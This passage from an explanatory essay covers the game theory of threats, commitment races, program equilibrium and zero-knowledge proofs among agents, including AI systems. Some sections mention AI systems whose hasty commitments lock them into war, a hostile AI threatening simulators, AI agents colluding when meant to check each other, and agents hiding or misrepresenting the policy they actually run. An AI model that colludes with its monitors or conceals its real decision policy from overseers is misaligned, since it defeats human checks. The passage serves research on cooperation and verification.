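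Critch expects such norms to protect boundaries. For example, a civilisation might need another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself. He doesn't claim that every civilisation would obey, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and follow these norms automatically.

The threat game can represent part of his argument. Suppose that other partners respond to Bob's threat by withdrawing trade worth d to him, whether or not Alice gives in. The threat then pays only if

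p > (c + d)/(g + c)

If d is 4, the threshold rises from 9% to 45%. Once d reaches 10, the threatener can't gain from the threat even if Alice always gives in.

This requires the others to work out what Bob does and to care about it. If he can hide his policy, they can't single him out, so secrecy could also protect threateners. Critch's argument gives reasons to expect norms against extortion, but nobody can observe how many distant civilisations hold them.

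### Racing to commit first

Bob can commit to punishing refusal, and Alice can commit to refusing. Daniel Kokotajlo warns in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents like these may each rush to commit first. He is concerned with agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. They will threaten anyone likely to give in, and they will give in to any threat that is credible enough, unless they worry about their reputation.

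His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw away her steering wheel wins. Similarly, a potential victim can win by committing to refuse before the threatener commits to punishing her. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Bob may live a billion years after Alice and still commit first, if she thinks about his commitment before making her own.

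Kokotajlo adds that in acausal bargaining, others may be observing an agent's thoughts, so the agent can't bluff and is under pressure to commit before it has thought carefully. Privacy would help by letting Alice deliberate in secret and reveal only her conclusion. But a secret key can't hide her deliberations from a simulator, who can give a copy of her a different key and watch it think.

Hasty commitments can be disastrous if agents make them without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

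Whether Alice should be predictable in such a race depends on whether Bob is paying attention. Suppose that in Chicken both drivers get 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 5. If Bob responds to Alice's odds, he swerves as long as her chance of swerving is below 1/3, so she does best by predictably driving straight. If he has already committed himself to driving straight, she should swerve. Let r be the chance that he has committed without looking:

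| Chance r that Bob has already committed | Alice's best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Always drive straight |
| Between 2/3 and 5/6 | Swerve just under a third of the time, using a private coin |
| Above 5/6 | Always swerve |

A private coin is best only in the middle range, where it gives her some protection against a crash without encouraging an attentive Bob to drive straight.

One proposal for using a private coin more systematically is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose Bob and Alice are dividing 10 units and she considers 5 each fair. If he demands 6, she can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects a little less than 5. This works only if he knows her odds but can't foresee how her coin lands. If he could foresee it, he would demand 6 only when she was going to accept.

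In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that this solves the problem, because the proposal assumes Bob will choose his demand in response to Alice's policy. Alice avoids adjusting her policy to Bob's because he could exploit her if she did, and Bob may avoid adjusting to hers for the same reason. They are then playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each may drive straight, expecting the other to swerve. Even if they share a decision theory, they may make incompatible demands if their evidence or expectations differ.

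Avoiding knowledge of the other side's commitment is a different kind of secrecy from hiding one's own. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes bargainers who can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. If Alice closes her channel, she can settle on her policy before Bob's threats can influence it. Closing the channel doesn't hide her policy from Bob, so the policy may still deter him.

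*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) builds on this idea. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In its example, a friendly civilisation simulates a hostile AI out of curiosity and finds it threatening to torture whoever is watching. The civilisation should have committed to refusing such threats before running any simulation. The post argues that there is little hurry, since the main deadline comes when an agent reads the other side's commitment, and the agent can delay reading it.

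The post also describes commitments that limit the damage if two sides demand too much. Each side claims 51% of a pie and promises to destroy some of the other's share, depending on how far the division departs from its claim. Both end up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

The solution's author gave it a 75% chance of working, then reported a possibly fatal flaw three days later. Suppose Bob makes himself like a rock with an ultimatum written on it, unable to back down, before he has any idea how Alice treats such rocks. She can't deter him by refusing, because he didn't take her refusal into account. She may therefore do better to yield to such rocks, so becoming one may benefit Bob after all.

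Before the author reported this flaw, a commenter had argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, even though the rock can no longer change its behaviour. If agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid where the rocks came from, others would come to suspect and refuse every rock. The author granted that this might be a better account of how commitment races could end fairly, but had become less certain that they do.

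## What cooperation does a secretive agent lose, and can proofs win it back?

An agent who hides how she decides also gives potential partners less reason to cooperate with her. Game theorists use program games to study the value of openness. Each player submits a computer program, which reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its player. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by submitting a different program.

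In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan discusses another prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob can each take $1 or give the other $3. Giving is cooperating, so if they choose directly, they get $1 each instead of $3. But they can each submit a program of the kind mentioned earlier, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both do, they get $3 each, and neither can gain by switching programs.

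Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004, proved more generally that programs of this sort can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold her down to. Game theorists call a result like this a folk theorem.

Secret keys cause trouble for programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. If Alice and Bob each put a different key in their code, the programs don't match and both take the dollar. If they store the keys outside the code, the programs match, but neither player can tell what the other's key will make the program do.

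### A program that simulates its opponent

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without examining the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself.
3. It then does whatever the opponent did in that simulation.

When two of these programs meet, Alice's may simulate Bob's, which may simulate Alice's, and so on. The chain has probability ε of stopping at each step, so it reaches n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it does the same, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

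Now suppose only Bob uses Oesterheld's program. Alice's program takes the dollar under a fraction q of her possible keys and otherwise gives Bob $3. Bob's program has to invent a key to simulate her, so the simulated Alice takes the dollar with probability q, whatever the real Alice does. By an original calculation, their expected payoffs in dollars are

Alice: 3 − q(2 − 3ε)

Bob: 3 − q(2 + ε)

With ε at 0.05, this gives:

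| Fraction of keys under which Alice takes the dollar | Alice's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.1 | $2.82 | $2.80 |
| 0.5 | $2.08 | $1.98 |
| 1 | $1.15 | $0.95 |

A key that occasionally makes Alice defect therefore loses her a little money without ending the cooperation. She does best if her key doesn't affect this choice at all.

If Alice doesn't let anyone read or run her program, she and the other player are in the ordinary game, where both take the dollar. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examine partial transparency, where a program might know only which family of AI models its opponent belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency let the players sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. The researchers were worried about AI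 agents colluding when they are supposed to check each other, so less cooperation may be better in that setting.

### When one simulation isn't enough

Private randomness can do more damage in other games. Cooper and colleagues describe one in which Bob has $3 and can keep it or send it to Alice. The money doubles on the way, and she can then be fair and return $4 of the $6, or be greedy and return nothing. Bob's payoff comes first:

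| | Alice is fair | Alice is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sends the money | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |
| Bob keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

Suppose Bob simulates Alice once, with an invented key, and sends the money if the simulated Alice is fair. If she is greedy under a fraction q of the keys, she can expect

(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

She would get $2 by always being fair, but she does best with q = 1/4, which gets her $2.25. Bob's average is then $3, so he gains nothing by dealing with her. If Bob could foresee her actual choice, this would deter her from being unfair, as in the earlier trust game.

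Bob can also deter her without knowing her key. He simulates her twice, with a different invented key each time, and sends the money only if she is fair both times. She can now expect

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³

This is below $2 for every q above 0, so she is always fair. Bob gets $4 and her key stays secret.

### Three pirates and a shared list

With three players, the number of simulations can double at every level, because each program usually simulates the other two and each simulated program does the same. With ε at 0.05, the process would finish only about 5% of the time.

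Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. If there are five, it simulates all the programs with shortened lists, on which the counts are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Simulations can only start others with lower counts, so the process has to end. The program then chooses its action like a player who remembers the earlier rounds of a repeated game. A simulated program can't detect that it is simulated, because nothing in its list shows whether anyone shortened it.

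A folk theorem holds for these programs when they have a shared list. They can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, including by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets more than the others could force her down to. The programs can also detect when a simulated program reads private random bits, and punish it.

A game about three pirates shows what happens without the shared list. They have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A defector can run off with 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing, but if all three defect, the third gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, which reduces his share to 9 if the others cooperate. One pirate hiring a lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates do, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9.

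Suppose the pirates share a list, ε is 0.1, and the other two both hire a lawyer whenever they have seen pirate 1 defect at a lower count. If pirate 1 always defects, she gets 14 when the count is 0, which happens 10% of the time, and 9 otherwise. She averages 9.5, so she would do better to cooperate.

Now give each pirate a private list. Pirate 1 defects under three-quarters of her possible lists, and does so in a way that makes all the simulations in a single run agree. Each of the others finds her defecting at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what she really does. Both therefore hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. When they don't, she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, so she can expect at least

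9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75

If the others punish her by defecting, she still averages about 10.66. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with private lists can't guarantee full cooperation here if they judge each other only by simulation. To catch a defection, a program needs a longer chain of simulations than the program that defects. Pirate 1 can choose to defect only in her longer chains, setting the cutoff so that these make up at least three-quarters of her runs. To deter her, pirate 2 must have even longer chains at least three-quarters of the time. But he could then defect in those, and she would need still longer chains just as often to deter him, so they can't both be deterred.

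The shortfall disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The exchange of favours in the first section has this form, because Bob's favour is worth 3 to Alice whether or not she does hers. In such games, players with private coins can still reach any outcome that independent choices allow, as long as each gets more than the payoff the other could hold them to. But each player must still be able to run the other's program.

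### Making shared randomness from private seeds

Players who can read each other's code can make their own shared list. Each player picks a random string of bits, called a seed, and puts it in their program. The programs combine the seeds with XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If Alice chooses her seed uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random whatever Bob's seed is, provided he chose it without knowing hers. The programs then stretch the result into a long pseudorandom list. Alice has to reveal her seed, but she can keep a separate key secret for other purposes.

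A seed of finite length can produce only a finite number of lists, so the count has a maximum. A program that reached this maximum would know it wasn't in a simulation and could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues expect the gain from defecting this way to vanish as the seeds get longer, but leave the details to future work.

Distant partners can't exchange seeds. They might both use a public sequence such as the digits of π, but Alice could then work out the real count in advance and write a program that defected only at that count. Every simulation at a lower count would show it cooperating.

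### How to prove something without revealing it

Alice can sometimes hide her program and still show what it will do. A zero-knowledge proof convinces Bob that a claim is true without telling him anything else. Suppose she wants to show him that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing it. She replaces the digits of her solution according to a secret random code, so that every 1 might become a 7, and lays the cells face down. Bob chooses a row, column or box, and she turns over its nine cells so he can check that all nine digits are different. He can instead ask to see the cells that were filled in at the start, and check that she recoded them consistently. They repeat this many times, with a new code each time.

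If the puzzle has no solution, at least one of the 28 possible checks fails, so Bob has at least a 1 in 28 chance of catching her in each round if he chooses a check at random. A cheat would survive 500 rounds only about once in 80 million attempts. Bob learns nothing about the solution, because in each round he sees only randomly coded digits that he could have written down himself. Cryptographers make this precise by requiring a simulator, which here means an algorithm that produces the same kind of conversation without knowing the solution.

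As an earlier section explained, if Bob knows Alice's program, he can prove without her help that it cooperates under every key. If part of her program is secret too, she needs zero-knowledge proofs. For example, she may want a reputation for never giving in to threats, although she would give in to a big enough one. Anyone who found out how big a threat it takes could exploit her.

One possible protocol uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Alice sends Bob her encrypted program. He runs a test on it whose encrypted output is a 0 or 1 with his digital signature, and sends her that output. She decrypts it, checks that it contains only the bit and his signature, and returns it to him. Because she can't forge his signature, he knows the answer came from his test.

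When Bob simulates Alice, she can't see which test he runs. He could promise to check whether she is trustworthy and instead find out whether she would pay a blackmailer. If the most she would pay is one of a million possible amounts, he could find it with 20 yes-or-no answers. A zero-knowledge proof of a claim they have both agreed on avoids this, because Alice decides what she is willing to prove.

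### Binding yourself to a hidden policy

Goethe once had his lawyer hold a secret minimum price for one of his works. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) retell the story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* and show how a seller can do without the lawyer. She publishes an encoded commitment to her rules and a zero-knowledge proof that they have the promised properties. After the buyers bid, she announces the outcome and proves that it follows from those rules, without ever revealing them. This works even if the rules involve chance. The buyers learn the result but not the odds, and can still check that she drew it honestly. The guarantees assume that nobody has enormous computing power and that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve.

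Alice could commit to a policy and a key in the same way, and later prove that her action followed from them. But if she picks the key herself, a proof that she cooperates under 90% of the keys doesn't protect Bob, because she could pick one of the other 10%. To prevent this, Alice can commit to a random string, Bob can reply with one of his own, and her key is the XOR of the two. Bob knows the key is random but can't work it out, because he never sees her string.

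Proofs can also help agents who refuse threats but look like agents who give in. If every refuser can prove it, a threatener can infer that anyone who offers no proof would probably give in. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a similar effect called unraveling, in which people who could verifiably reveal what they know act as if they had all revealed it.

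### Revealing a secret only to the right partner

Sometimes Alice needs to tell Bob the secret itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that making commitments depend on the other side's commitments may be impractical, because agents would have to reveal their strategies or source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how agents can make such disclosure conditional too.

In their main example, two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing how strong country 2 is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 1 and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 would win 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, so a strong one needs an offer of at least 0.7 and a weak one at least 0.1. If country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that country 2 is strong, it expects 0.82 from offering 0.1 and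 only 0.3 from offering 0.7, so it makes the low offer. If country 2 is in fact strong, they go to war and lose a total of 0.2.

Country 2 could show its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 may prefer war to inspection. Conditional disclosure solves this problem by letting country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to accept an agreed division and not to attack.

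DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as the others' punishment would, including the efficient ones. They also extend Oesterheld's program to carry out the scheme. They assume that players can verify what others disclose and all see the same random signal, and they acknowledge that current systems can't do all of this.

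### Is Alice running the program she described?

A proof about a program doesn't show that Alice runs it. She could show Bob a valid proof about a cooperative program and then use a different one to decide. Program games avoid this problem by assumption, since the program a player submits determines their move.

Canetti and colleagues' method partly solves this problem by making Alice prove afterwards that her action came from the policy she had committed to. If she cheats, she will almost certainly fail the check. But Bob can run the check only after he sees her action and receives her messages, so it deters her only if someone can punish her for failing. If she and Bob have no causal contact, he can't find out what she did.

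### Proofs without a conversation

The Sudoku proof works only if Alice doesn't know which check Bob will choose. If she knew he would check a particular row, she could put nine different digits in that row and anything in the rest of the grid. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs therefore need messages in both directions or some common setup. Kilian and Petrank describe a setup in which both parties read the same public random string. The proof's reliability and secrecy depend on the string really being random. Disconnected agents can't exchange messages, and they have no string that they have both agreed to trust.

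Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a proof system can't be fully zero-knowledge if it uses no interaction or setup and never accepts a false claim. Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, got around this by weakening the definition. A proof system is "effectively zero-knowledge" if a chosen system of axioms has no short proof that a simulator doesn't exist, even if no simulator exists.

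His construction uses a decoy. Suppose Alice has solved a puzzle and wants to prove that it has a solution.

1. She takes a second puzzle that has no solution, although the standard axioms of mathematics provide no short proof of this.
2. She writes a proof that at least one of the two puzzles has a solution, using a method that hides which one she solved.
3. Since the decoy has no solution, hers must have one, so nobody can use this method to prove something false.
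4. If the decoy did have a solution, anyone who knew it could write an equally convincing proof without solving Alice's puzzle. That person would be a simulator, and the proof would reveal nothing about her solution.

The decoy has no solution, but she is protected as long as there is no short proof of that. Suppose an efficient attack broke a security property, and the axioms had a short proof that the attack would fail if a simulator existed. Running the attack and recording its success would then give a short proof that no simulator existed, and therefore that the decoy had no solution. By assumption, there is no such proof.

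Ilango shows that a single-message proof can keep every security property of zero-knowledge that someone could test by running an attack. His result relies on well-studied conjectures. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American in *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* that he considered it the most creative and consequential paper on such proofs in at least a decade.

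Alice could use this method to publish one proof about her hidden policy that anyone could check without contacting her. But she would lose deniability. Bob can't convince anyone else with his record of the Sudoku conversation, because he could have made it up. He could pass on a written proof, though, and it would convince a threatener as much as it convinced him.

### A proof the partner can't receive

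With Ilango's method, Bob doesn't have to reply, but he still has to receive Alice's message. A disconnected partner would have to compute her proof himself. To do so the way she does, he would need her hidden program or key, which would already let him examine her policy directly.

He could also search all possible messages for valid proofs. These would show that certain encoded commitments contain cooperative policies, but he couldn't tell which commitments real agents had made, because the search would also find equally valid proofs for agents who don't exist.

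Asking a simulated Alice for a proof doesn't help Bob either. Her proof would be about the program and key he gave her, so he would still have to work out how closely they resembled those of real agents. If he knows enough about the design of real agents to work that out, he can predict their behaviour without a proof.
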